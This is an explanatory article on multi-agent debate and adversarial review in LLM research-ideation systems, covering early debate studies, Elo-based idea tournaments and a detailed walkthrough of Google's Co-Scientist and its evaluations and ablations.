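# Multi-agent debate and adversarial review in AI research-ideation systems: do they improve ideas?

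## What is adversarial review in an AI system that proposes research?

A research-ideation system is an AI system that takes a research goal and returns hypotheses or research proposals. Adversarial review is any step in which an agent tries to refute, reject or outrank an idea before the system accepts it. These systems now run on large language models (LLMs), and many split the work among several agents, each an LLM with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools and memory. One agent might search the literature while another drafts hypotheses and a third, the critic, looks for faults in the drafts. Some systems call the critic a reviewer, a skeptic or a methodologist. Google's Co-Scientist, the best-known system that uses adversarial review, makes hypotheses compete in a tournament.

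Suppose a biologist asks the system why honeybee colonies near farmland lose so many workers in late summer. One agent hypothesizes that a common fungicide kills helpful gut bacteria and leaves the bees open to infection, and it proposes comparing hives near farms with hives in woodland. A critic agent objects that farmland bees also eat a poorer mix of pollen, which could change their gut bacteria without any fungicide, so the comparison could not separate the two causes. The first agent then revises the plan to keep bees in cages on identical pollen, give half of them the fungicide, expose them all to the same parasite, and count the deaths.

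Real systems extend this exchange to more agents and rounds. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), several expert agents each propose a research problem, then develop one proposal together. A critic checks every draft for scientific contribution, soundness, consistency, feasibility and clarity, and the experts answer its objections. In the last round, the experts may not introduce new directions. A moderator agent then writes the final proposal and lists any unresolved objections as limitations.

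The revised bee hypothesis is easier to test than the draft, but it is no more novel, and nobody yet knows whether it is true. Anyone who claims that review improves ideas has to specify whether the ideas became more testable, more novel or more likely to be true.

### Debate began with questions that have answers

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise over one or more rounds. The method entered the language-model literature in May 2023 with tasks unrelated to proposing research. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of a model the same question. They then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it for an updated response, and repeated this step.

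One of their questions asks how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225, and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrected its count of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 one round later.

Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67% for a single agent to 82% for three agents debating over two rounds. A majority vote among agents that never saw each other's work reached only 69%, so the exchange itself seems to have helped. The differences were smaller on grade-school word problems, where one agent scored 77%, the vote 81% and debate 85%. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one. Du and colleagues noticed that the models gave way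 to each other rather easily, and that prompts making them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used debate to address what they called "Degeneration-of-Thought". A model that has settled on an answer tends to confirm it when asked to reflect, even when the answer is wrong. They instructed two debaters to disagree and had a judge decide when to stop. In a typical question, the model had to work out how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle three times its radius. Self-reflection confirmed the intuitive but wrong answer, three, while in the debate the opposing debater pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, which makes four. On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection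 and 37% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51% without debate.

Designers of research-ideation systems adopted multi-agent debate and much of the reasoning behind it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), for instance, justifies its debating panels on the ground that a lone agent tends to confirm the hypotheses it generates. A research goal, however, has no known answer to check against. Anyone can check the sum when agents converge on 595 gems, but if they converge on a hypothesis about bees, it takes an experiment to find out whether they followed a good argument or merely gave way to one another.

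### Four jobs that share a name

In ideation, "debate" now refers to at least four tasks: improving an idea, filtering out bad ideas, ranking those that remain, and generating new ideas through discussion.

The bee hypothesis is an example of review improving an idea. This could work because faults may be easier to spot in a finished draft than to avoid while writing, and because a critic's instructions direct it to problems that the drafting agent had no reason to look for. *AutoResearchClaw* divides the work among three roles: an "Innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "Pragmatist" checks them against hardware and time budgets, and a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses and confounding factors. However, a reviser can satisfy a critic by cutting whatever drew the objection, which may be the only unusual part of the proposal. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) guards against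 this in an experimental refinement loop by marking a "novel core" that no edit may weaken.

Filtering rejects some ideas and leaves the rest unchanged. It is appealing when a system produces more ideas than anyone can read. For example, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model generate 4,000 seed ideas for each research topic. A filter only has to detect failures, such as a proposal that repeats a published paper or needs data that do not exist, but it can also reject a good idea for looking odd.

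Ranking requires finer judgement because it compares one decent idea with another. Si and colleagues used a five-round Swiss-system tournament. In each round, a model compared pairs of proposals with similar running scores, and the winner of each pair earned one point. Other systems keep an Elo rating, a relative score that rises or falls after each match. Agents can also debate what score an idea deserves. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), analyst agents scrutinise a proposal's method and an evaluator agent makes the final decision. The score serves as a training signal for the model that writes ideas, but the debate doesn't change the proposal itself.

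Conversation can also be a source of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) gives its model a "debate action" with five settings. At the lowest, the model writes a single exchange with a senior colleague in the same area about the details of the proposal. At the highest, it writes an unstructured, philosophical discussion with experts from a completely different discipline. These conversations don't need a winner. The hope is that an imagined chemist will introduce a concept that the original prompt would not have produced. A useful session might therefore generate more ideas and stranger ones, which is roughly the opposite of a filter's purpose.

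A system can be good at one of these jobs and useless at another. Ranking, for example, can make the output look better without improving any idea. If a system writes ten ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, a perfect judge that keeps the best one will, on average, keep an idea about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose scores correlate with true quality at only 0.4 will still keep one about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. Conversely, a critic might improve all ten drafts in a system that then chooses badly among them. A filter that reliably catches impossible experiments might do no better than chance at choosing between two possible ones, and a cross-disciplinary conversation might widen the range of ideas while lowering their average quality.

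Many systems combine these jobs, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) describes debate in Co-Scientist as both filtering out weak ideas and driving exploration. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), however, argues that debate scores, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents all amount to one model grading another, so more matches amplify whatever the judging model rewards without adding a new kind of evidence. This objection applies most strongly to ranking and filtering. It applies less to a critic that finds a contradictory paper or a missing control, because a scientist can check those findings.

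### What counts as a better idea

Five qualities come up repeatedly in tests of these systems.

- **Novelty** is how far an idea differs from published work. People can rate it, models can rate it, or researchers can measure it against the literature. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, retrieve up to ten related papers, have three models rate from 0 to 10 how much of the proposed method those papers have already applied to the same problem, and subtract the average from 10.
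- **Feasibility** is whether anyone could test the idea with the methods, data and resources available.
- **Impact** is whether a successful result would matter. Shahhosseini and colleagues contrast the feasibility question, "can this be done?", with the impact question, "does it matter?"
- **Validity** is whether the hypothesis is correct. Ding and colleagues separate novelty that a judge perceives from novelty that survives an outside check, and most tests of ideation measure only the perceived kind.
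- **Variety** belongs to a set of ideas and not to any one of them. Si and colleagues found only about 200 distinct ideas among each 4,000 their model wrote.

The Vendi score is one measure of variety, which Shahhosseini and colleagues describe as the effective number of distinct items in a set. A program turns each idea into a vector, builds a table of how similar every pair is, and computes the table's eigenvalues, scaled so that they sum to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the scaled eigenvalues. A set of three ideas scores about 1 if they are near-copies and 3 if they are unrelated.

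Novelty and feasibility need special care because one often falls when the other rises. Researchers can test an idea close to existing work using that work's datasets, protocols and points of comparison, but they may have to build all of these for an idea far from it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes LDC, an idea generator with adjustable controls for such qualities. Raising the weight on novelty from 1 to 4 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 and reduced the feasibility score from 6.1 to 4.9. Mo and colleagues found a similar contrast when comparing 33 models. Llama-4 Maverick, a weak performer overall, produced the most feasible ideas, scoring 6.87 out of 10 for feasibility but only 2.63 for originality.

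This is only a tendency. In Yu and colleagues' tests with the model GLM-5.2, their own system beat a rival ideation agent on both originality (6.9 against 6.5) and feasibility (4.6 against 3.4). Si and colleagues collected 298 reviews from human experts, in which novelty and feasibility were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). The experts' overall scores correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A system could therefore earn a better overall score while its ideas became harder to carry out.

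### Measuring what review adds

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores ideas or chooses the better of two. *IdeaScientist* (2026) collects evidence that these judges disagree with one another, favour their own output and reward style. Liang and colleagues had earlier found that a judge favoured the debater running on the same model. A judge that relies only on its training can also call an idea new because the earlier paper was not in its training data. Mo and colleagues address this with grounding, which means tying a claim or criticism to outside evidence. Their judges must justify each originality score against papers retrieved for the purpose.

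Even a consistent judge may be measuring the wrong thing. In *HindSight* (2026), the ideas that an LLM judge rated more novel were somewhat less likely to resemble research that scientists later published (a correlation of −0.29). Resemblance to later papers is an imperfect measure, since an original idea might match nothing for years, but the result is a reason not to treat a novelty score as a prediction of what scientists will publish.

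Yu and colleagues' system builds proposals through formal creative moves, such as carrying an analogy from one field to another, and it beat a single prompt on novelty. The team then ran an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. They compared ten versions of the process on two models and found no consistent gain in quality over letting the model revise freely.

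An ablation that removes the critic also removes the model calls that the critic and the reviser would have made. Extra calls can raise quality in other ways, so the ablation cannot isolate the effect of criticism. In Du and colleagues' majority-vote comparison, for example, three voting agents make three calls, while three agents that answer and then revise make at least six. An equal-compute comparison avoids this problem by giving each method the same number of model calls or tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The usual baseline is best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N independent ideas and keeps the one a judge prefers, with no debate. When Mo and colleagues made this comparison for their refinement loop, in which a panel of simulated experts reviews each draft, picking the best of three independent ideas did as well as the loop or better.

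## How does Google's Co-Scientist criticise, debate and rank ideas?

Google's Co-Scientist generates, filters, ranks and improves ideas in one continuous process. Gottweis and Natarajan's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (2025) introduced the system in February 2025, when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Google published the work in *Nature* on May 19, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), released the same day, lists the same agents as the 2025 announcement.

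A Supervisor agent assigns work to six others. Generation writes hypotheses, Reflection reviews them, and Ranking runs a tournament between them. Proximity measures how similar the hypotheses are, Evolution writes new ones based on the best, and Meta-review collects lessons from the reviews and matches. Reflection does most of the criticism, and Google DeepMind calls it a "virtual peer reviewer". No agent has the title of skeptic or methodologist. Ranking also looks for weaknesses when it compares two ideas, and Evolution does so before it rewrites one, so switching off a single agent would not show how much criticism contributes.

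### From a research goal to a hypothesis

In one of Google's examples, a scientist asks Co-Scientist for a new hypothesis about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The hypothesis has to involve the phosphorylation of a nucleoporin. Nucleoporins are proteins that form the pores through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, which often changes how the protein behaves. The scientist also asks for a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment.

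The system turns this request into a plan that lists the scientist's preferences, the qualities to judge and any constraints. For the ALS goal, the qualities are novelty and feasibility, and the hypothesis must also be correct. These criteria go into the prompts of the agents that write, review and compare hypotheses, so a scientist who cares mostly about cheap experiments can influence which ideas win the tournament by saying so in the goal.

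The Supervisor then places tasks in a queue, and separate worker processes carry them out in parallel. The Supervisor periodically counts the hypotheses that still need a review, checks the tournament's progress, and compares how well new and rewritten ideas are doing. It uses these figures to decide how much work to give each agent. For example, it can give Evolution more turns if rewritten hypotheses keep winning. A run therefore has no fixed sequence of writing, reviewing and ranking. The amount of computation also varies, because the system can use more when more is available.

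The Generation agent can produce a hypothesis in four ways. It can search the web and build on the articles it finds. It can look for a chain of intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were all true. It can look for directions that the existing hypotheses have missed. Or it can simulate a debate among experts.

Google asks the model to play one expert in a debate with others. The first speaker proposes three different hypotheses. Each later speaker reads the transcript, asks questions, points out weaknesses, suggests improvements and ends with a revised hypothesis. Google suggests three to five turns and allows at most ten. The model then writes out the final hypothesis in full. Google asks it to be bold and creative, but also helpful and collaborative.

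This exchange is less adversarial than the early question-answering debates. Every later speaker starts from the opening speaker's three ideas instead of an independent answer, and all the experts work towards the same hypothesis instead of taking opposing sides. The format suits developing an idea, but it does less to stop the group from settling early on a mediocre one.

Suppose the experts settle on this hypothesis. In ageing motor neurons, a stress-activated enzyme attaches phosphate groups to Nup62, a nucleoporin in the central channel of the pore. The added negative charge slows the import of TDP-43, a protein that belongs mostly in the nucleus. TDP-43 then builds up outside the nucleus and clumps together, and the cell dies. To test this, they propose growing motor neurons from patients' stem cells, blocking the enzyme with a drug, and checking whether TDP-43 returns to the nucleus.

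### Six kinds of review

The hypothesis now goes to Reflection, which starts with an initial review. The model checks whether the hypothesis is correct, novel, well constructed and safe. It does this without searching the web, so it can miss an earlier paper that makes the same proposal. The review is meant to discard unsuitable ideas before the system does much work on them. It should reject, for instance, a version of the ALS hypothesis that placed Nup62 in the cell's outer membrane. The system keeps hypotheses that it flags as unsafe out of the tournament.

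A hypothesis that survives gets a full review. This time Reflection searches the web, reads relevant articles, and examines the assumptions and reasoning in much more detail. To judge novelty, it first summarises which parts of the hypothesis are already known. In the ALS case, it should find that TDP-43 builds up outside the nucleus in most patients and that several research groups have reported damaged nuclear pores. The new part is the claim that phosphates on Nup62 connect the two. The written review stays with the hypothesis, and Ranking reads it before a match, so a bad review can make the hypothesis less likely to win without removing it.

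Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses against literature and data. Besides searching the web, the system can consult ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules and their effects, and UniProt, a database of proteins. UniProt would be useful here because it records where on a protein researchers have observed phosphate groups. If it listed no phosphate groups on Nup62 that the enzyme could plausibly have attached, the critic would have a specific objection that a scientist could check. These checks still depend on finding the right evidence, and Gottweis and Natarajan say the system's literature reviews, factuality checks and cross-checks with external tools need improvement.

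Deep verification takes the argument apart. Reflection divides the hypothesis into its assumptions, divides those into smaller ones, and checks each one separately, without the surrounding story. The ALS hypothesis assumes, among other things, that:

- the enzyme is overactive in patients' motor neurons;
- the enzyme can attach phosphates to Nup62;
- those phosphates slow the import of TDP-43;
- a drug that blocks the enzyme would reveal what the phosphates on Nup62 do.

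These assumptions fit together so smoothly that a reader could easily miss a weak one. The assumption about the drug looks wrong when considered on its own, because an enzyme of this kind acts on many proteins, and any of them might be responsible if TDP-43 returned to the nucleus.

Reflection then assesses whether the error is fundamental. This one ruins the experiment but leaves the proposed mechanism intact, so a later revision could fix it. The researchers could leave the enzyme alone and instead alter Nup62 so that it no longer accepts phosphates at the relevant sites. If the enzyme could not act on Nup62 at all, the central claim would fail, and the system could reasonably filter out the hypothesis. A critic that treated every error as fatal would favour familiar ideas over novel ones, because other people have already debugged the experiments used to test familiar ideas.

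The observation review turns from the hypothesis to results that scientists already have. Reflection takes a published article, lists the relevant observations, and asks whether scientists would expect to see them if the hypothesis were true. It also asks whether the observations already have an established cause and whether any of them contradict the hypothesis. It then chooses one of five verdicts:

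- the observations already have a known explanation;
- the hypothesis could explain them, but another explanation is more likely;
- the hypothesis supplies a missing piece;
- the observations are neutral;
- the observations disprove the hypothesis.

The system treats an observation as neutral if scientists would expect it whether or not the hypothesis is true. This matters because a loosely worded hypothesis is compatible with almost any observation. If the hypothesis explains a puzzling observation, the system adds that observation to the hypothesis as support.

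The ALS hypothesis would face an objection at this stage. Some patients have ALS because of mutations in the SOD1 gene, and TDP-43 usually stays in its normal place in their neurons. A mechanism that depends on misplaced TDP-43 cannot explain those cases. A human researcher would probably respond by limiting the claim to other patients, which would make it easier to defend.

In a simulation review, the model works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step and looks for places where it might fail. For example, Nup62 helps many proteins through the pore, so if phosphates slowed them all, the neuron might die long before TDP-43 had time to accumulate. The hypothesis would need to explain why TDP-43 is affected more than the other proteins. Google reasons that large models may have learned enough about how the world works to simulate such processes. But the simulation consists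 of text, and if the model misunderstands nuclear pores, the simulation will contain the same error. A laboratory result could correct it, and Schmidgall and colleagues have since extended Co-Scientist to work with real experiments in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026).

In the last kind of review, the tournament review, Reflection looks for recurring problems in the hypotheses it has reviewed and the results of their matches, then adapts its full reviews accordingly. For example, if several ALS hypotheses lost because their experiments relied on drugs with too many side effects, later reviews can check for this problem from the start.

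Ding and colleagues' objection to models grading models applies most to the initial and simulation reviews, which use no outside evidence, and least to the full and observation reviews, which can cite a particular paper.

### How two hypotheses compete

Reviewed hypotheses enter what Google DeepMind calls a "tournament of ideas". Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, which the Ranking agent adjusts after every match. Google DeepMind compares the approach to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its earlier systems for playing Go and StarCraft II, which also improved through competition. The comparison is limited, because a language model decides which hypothesis wins a match, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner of a game.

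Co-Scientist uses debates to compare pairs of hypotheses near the top of the ranking. These typically last three to five turns and at most ten, like the debates that Generation runs. Google asks the model to simulate a panel of experts who favour neither hypothesis and know that only one can go ahead. The panel summarises both ideas and their reviews, then raises questions and discusses weaknesses. It considers whether each idea is likely to be correct, useful, detailed, novel and worth carrying out, and then names the better one.

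The system compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn, which takes less compute. The model reads the two ideas and their reviews, writes a short rationale, and picks a winner. Google instructs it to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews. This is sensible because two reviews written separately may use the same scale differently, so a 7 in one could be equivalent to a 5 in the other. Comparing the two ideas directly doesn't require a common scale.

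Google uses longer debates for top-ranked ideas partly because it expects a discussion over several turns to reduce ordering bias, the tendency of an LLM judge to favour an idea because of where it appears in the prompt. A more direct check would be to run each match again with the order reversed and see whether the same idea wins, although that would double the number of matches.

Co-Scientist uses debate during generation to revise the wording and content of a hypothesis. During ranking, it uses debate to compare two hypotheses and update their ratings, without changing the hypotheses themselves.

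A match also does not give an independent second opinion on a review, because the panel reads the review before debating. Suppose Reflection wrongly concludes that an earlier paper already tested the effect of phosphates on Nup62. The panel may then treat the hypothesis as not new, and the hypothesis could lose several matches because of the same mistake. Those losses would look like agreement among several judges, even though all of them had read the same faulty review.

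### Working out an Elo rating

An Elo rating turns the results of matches into a ranking, even when most pairs of ideas never meet. The method first calculates how likely each idea is to win, given the current ratings. For idea A, with rating Ra, against idea B, with rating Rb, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two ideas with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. An idea with a lead of 100 points has an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76. After the match, the new rating is

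R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K sets how far a single match can move a rating. A higher K lets the ranking react faster but also makes it jumpier.

If K is 32, for example, and the ALS hypothesis beats a rival when both are rated 1200, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and rises to 1216, while the rival falls to 1184. A new hypothesis then enters at 1200 and faces the ALS hypothesis, now the leader. The newcomer's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(16/400)), or about 0.477. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.477), or about 16.7 points, and takes the lead at 1216.7, while the ALS hypothesis drops to 1199.3.

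Early rankings are fragile, since one doubtful decision was enough to change the leader. When the gap between two ratings is larger, an upset changes them more and an expected result changes them less. An idea rated 1400 gains only about 8 points for beating one rated 1200, but drops about 24 if it loses. Over many matches, this tends to correct ratings that are too high or too low, as long as the judge's decisions partly reflect the quality of the ideas.

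The Elo formula cannot show whether the ideas improve. Every new idea enters at 1200, and whatever one idea gains in a match, its opponent loses, so the average rating always stays at 1200. A run that produced a hundred terrible hypotheses would have the same average as a run that produced a hundred brilliant ones, and its top hypothesis would also have a high rating.

Elo would produce a ranking even if the judge picked winners at random. With K at 32, the ratings of 100 equally good ideas would reach a standard deviation of about 54 points after a few dozen matches each. The leader would typically be rated around 1335, which would give it an expected score of almost 0.7 against an average idea, although it was no better than the rest. Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge the underlying problem when they describe Elo as an automatic evaluation that "is not based on an independent ground truth".

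### Who plays whom

A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 possible pairs, and a long debate for each would take a lot of compute. Co-Scientist therefore prioritises matches between similar hypotheses and matches that include new or highly ranked ones.

New hypotheses need matches because their starting rating contains no information. The top-ranked hypotheses need them because the scientist is most likely to read those ideas and Evolution draws on them, so ranking mistakes there do the most harm. Similar hypotheses are useful opponents because the judge can concentrate on what differs. If phosphates on Nup62 are the cause in both proposals but the enzymes differ, the panel can discuss the evidence for each enzyme. Comparing either proposal with one about a completely different nucleoporin would be harder.

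Proximity supplies the information for these pairings. It calculates how similar the hypotheses are, given the research goal, and builds a graph that places related ones close together. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, it also removes duplicates. Google DeepMind says Proximity's clusters help the system explore a diverse range of ideas. Proximity does not criticise ideas, but without it, versions of the same proposal could fill the top of the ranking.

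Matching similar ideas can make Elo ratings misleading, because ratings are comparable only when enough matches connect the ideas. If the Nup62 hypotheses are mostly matched against each other, and hypotheses about another nucleoporin are too, the best idea in a weak group could earn about the same rating as the best idea in a strong group. Matches between the top ideas from different groups would gradually reveal the difference, which is another reason to give top-ranked ideas more matches. How well this works depends on how many of these cross-group matches a run includes.

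### Revisions have to earn their place

The Evolution agent tries to produce better hypotheses from highly ranked ones. It can fill gaps in the reasoning by looking up literature, repair a faulty assumption, make an experiment more practical, or simplify a hypothesis so that it is easier to test. It can also combine the best parts of several hypotheses or use them as inspiration for a new one. When the agent is meant to move away from existing ideas, Google prompts the model to look for analogies and not just combine existing methods.

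For the ALS hypothesis, Evolution might keep the mechanism and replace the drug experiment with one that uses the altered version of Nup62. It might also restrict the claim to patients without SOD1 mutations. In a bolder rewrite, it could borrow from a competing hypothesis and propose that the phosphates make Nup62 itself form clumps, which then trap TDP-43.

The Evolution agent adds each revision to the pool as a separate hypothesis, which then has to compete, and leaves the original unchanged. Google keeps the original because some revisions make an idea worse. If the altered-Nup62 version turns out to be impractical, the original is still in the pool with its rating intact.

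An unusual proposal therefore survives even if a revision cuts its most original part. But it still has to compete in the tournament. If the judge consistently favours detailed, conventional plans, the tamer version will rise in the rankings and the unusual one will fall. Evolution works from top-ranked hypotheses, so the next revisions will then start from the tamer version.

A revision also starts at 1200, whatever rating its parent had. With K at 32, it would need eight straight wins against opponents rated 1200 to pass 1300, or fewer against stronger opponents. The system gives new hypotheses priority, which helps the revision get matches. But every revision requires more reviews and matches. When a revised hypothesis finishes at the top, the final ranking is not enough to tell whether criticism improved it or the judge just had more candidates to choose from.

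### Feedback without retraining

Reflection comments on one hypothesis at a time. Meta-review summarises the criticisms that recur across those comments and the tournament debates. Google instructs it to concentrate on lessons that could help with future proposals and not to evaluate individual ones. In the ALS run, it might report that many proposals rely on drugs that affect too many proteins, or that many explain why neurons die but not why motor neurons die first.

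The system then appends this feedback to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Generation's prompt now includes the warning about drugs, and Reflection's includes a reminder to check for the same fault. The weights of the underlying Gemini model stay the same, whereas training would change them. This method is quick, needs no training data, and lets a person inspect exactly what the agents have "learned", but it relies on the model's ability to use a long prompt.

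Gottweis and Natarajan describe the result as a self-improving cycle. Whether the ideas improve or merely adapt to the reviewers depends on the quality of the feedback. A warning about poorly targeted drugs would help almost any biologist. But if the reviewers tended to dismiss hypotheses that lacked support from earlier studies, the Meta-review agent would report that lack of support as a common weakness. The Generation agent would then write hypotheses with more precedent, and the Reflection agent would judge precedent more strictly. The problem would not show up in the ratings, because the writers, reviewers and judges would all be following the same advice.

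The Meta-review agent also combines the top-ranked hypotheses into a research overview for the scientist, which sets out promising directions, explains why they matter and suggests experiments. The Generation agent uses the same overview as a guide to areas the system has yet to explore.

### Where scientists step in

A scientist writes the goal at the start and can refine it after seeing the first hypotheses. For example, a scientist who receives twenty ALS proposals that all require brain tissue from patients might add that the laboratory only has cell cultures. The goal shapes the criteria for writing, reviewing and ranking hypotheses, so this addition affects every later stage.

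Scientists can also enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, and the Evolution agent can combine these with hypotheses from the Generation agent. A scientist's hypothesis is then compared with more alternatives than it usually would be before an experiment, but by the same LLM judge. A low rating means that the judge preferred other hypotheses, and the scientist may disagree.

The scientist's reviews may be the most valuable contribution. An ALS researcher might know that a promising antibody for detecting phosphates on Nup62 does not work, or that another laboratory tried the experiment and never published the failure. Debate between copies of a model would not reveal either fact if it is not in the literature. Co-Scientist accepts such comments in ordinary language and uses them in later rounds alongside its own reviews. The scientist can also point the system to particular papers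 or ask it to pursue one direction further. The scientist then decides which hypothesis, if any, to test experimentally.

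## What do Google's own tests show about review and debate?

Google has tested Co-Scientist on exam questions, with expert readers and in laboratories. Most of the results appeared in a 2025 preprint, and the 2026 *Nature* paper added tests of what individual parts contribute. Google DeepMind attributes the system's reliability to the combination of its tournament, literature checks and specialised tools. Most of the tests measure these together, so they are better evidence about Co-Scientist than about debate.

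### Ratings that rise during a run

Google divided its runs on 203 research goals into ten stages each, and recorded the Elo rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten at each stage. Both tended to rise and had not levelled off by the end.

Elo points only pass from one hypothesis to another, and a Gemini model picks the winner of each match. A rising curve therefore shows that later ideas beat earlier ones in matches that the system itself scores.

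The rising ratings show that the system's own judge preferred the hypotheses produced after hours of reviewing and rewriting. But the ratings would also rise if the judge favored proposals that looked thorough and the Evolution agent kept adding backup experiments that no laboratory would run. The ratings also don't isolate the effect of debate, because hypotheses written late in a run can draw on earlier literature searches, Meta-review's feedback and previous winners.

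Google also used Elo to compare Co-Scientist with people and with other models. Seven biomedical experts set 15 research goals and wrote their best guesses at the solutions. Google then rated these guesses alongside Co-Scientist's hypotheses and answers from several single models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Given enough time, Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher ratings than the experts' guesses and the other models' answers. Some of the newer models came fairly close with much less computation.

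The experts were at a disadvantage because each wrote a best guess without knowing what the judge rewarded, while Co-Scientist could revise its ideas after many rounds of feedback from similar judges. The result shows that Co-Scientist's ideas can meet the system's own standards better than an expert's unrevised guess. It doesn't show whether experts would agree with those standards, which Google tested on some of the same goals.

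### Exam questions as a check on the judge

Google tested the tournament's ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Co-Scientist produced answers, the tournament rated them, and Google compared the ratings with the answer key. Answers with higher ratings were generally more likely to be correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

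This is useful evidence that the ratings reflect more than the judge's taste in prose. But the 78.4% figure does not show how much the ranking helped. If three-quarters of all the answers had been correct, picking one at random would have scored 75%.

The result applies only partly to open research. A judge that can spot false statements or faulty reasoning in an exam answer can probably spot some of them in a hypothesis too. But exam questions have settled answers, and the model may have learned the relevant facts in training. If nobody has tested the hypothesis in the earlier ALS example, that phosphates on Nup62 slow the import of TDP-43, the model cannot have learned whether it is true.

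GPQA also doesn't measure novelty, because every question already had a known answer. A judge that always preferred established views to surprising ones could score very well on GPQA and still reject the best idea in a research tournament.

### What the experts preferred

Experts compared Co-Scientist's output on 11 of the 15 goals with that of three single models (two versions of Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1). They did not know which system had produced which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst) and the highest average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

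If the experts had no preference, each system would have averaged a rank of 2.5, for a total of 27.5 over the 11 goals. Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26. If one expert had ranked one Co-Scientist answer two places lower, that 1.5-point lead would have disappeared. If the experts had ranked the answers at random, Co-Scientist would have done at least this well about two times in five.

The test is also too small to rule out an advantage for Co-Scientist. With only 11 rankings, an average of 2.36 is compatible with a true average from about 1.7, which would make Co-Scientist a clear favourite, to about 3.0, which would put it behind its rivals. Still, the experts' slight preference looks very different from the automatic ratings, in which Co-Scientist overtook every competitor. The experts' rankings are better evidence of what scientists think of these ideas.

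Even a decisive win for Co-Scientist would not have shown that debate helped, because the system used far more computation than a single model answering once and could search the literature. A fairer comparison would have been best-of-N selection with one Gemini model, using the same search tools and the same amount of computation.

### Switching parts on and off

The ablations in the *Nature* paper test the effect of review more directly. Several use AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a critic's scores separate good items from bad ones.

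Suppose a critic scores ten correct answers and ten incorrect ones, which makes 100 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half. A critic that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect critic gets 1. If the critic were harsher and took two points off every score, the AUC would stay the same because the order would not change.

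| Part added | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Novelty score given to already published ideas (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Search | AUC of reviews on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Meta-review | AUC of reviews on a constructed set | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review | AUC of reviews on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Evolution | Precision | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution | Self-rated quality | 4.7 | 5.6 |

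Search had the most striking effect. The reviewer gave fairly high novelty scores to ideas that scientists had already published, and adding search cut those scores by more than half. Search can therefore save a scientist from spending months on a question that somebody else has answered. But this benefit depends on new ideas keeping their scores, because a reviewer that had become harsher about everything would also mark down the published ones.

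Search barely improved the reviewer's ability to tell correct exam answers from incorrect ones. With search, the reviewer put about eight more pairs per thousand in the right order. But GPQA is a weak test of search, because its questions are designed to be hard for people to answer by searching the web (the "GP" stands for "Google-proof"). Search might help more with a hypothesis that relies on a claim some paper contradicts.

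The level of these scores matters more than the small changes. Even with search, the reviewer has an AUC of 0.651, so it gets about a third of the pairs wrong. That is better than chance and may be good enough to shorten a long list, but it is a poor basis for discarding an idea after a single bad review.

Meta-review's feedback raised the reviewer's score from 0.521, close to chance, to 0.597 on a set of examples that Google constructed for the test. On GPQA the gain was only 0.005. This may be because Meta-review passes on recurring criticisms, and exam questions on unrelated topics have few faults in common. Hypotheses written for one research goal may share more faults. A test on real hypotheses with known outcomes would be more informative than either set.

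The results for Co-Scientist's evolution step come closest to showing that the system can improve ideas, because this step rewrites ideas instead of scoring them. Precision, the share of the system's outputs that are correct, rose by 4.5 percentage points, or about one extra correct output in every 22. The system's own quality ratings also rose, but they have the same weakness as the Elo curves.

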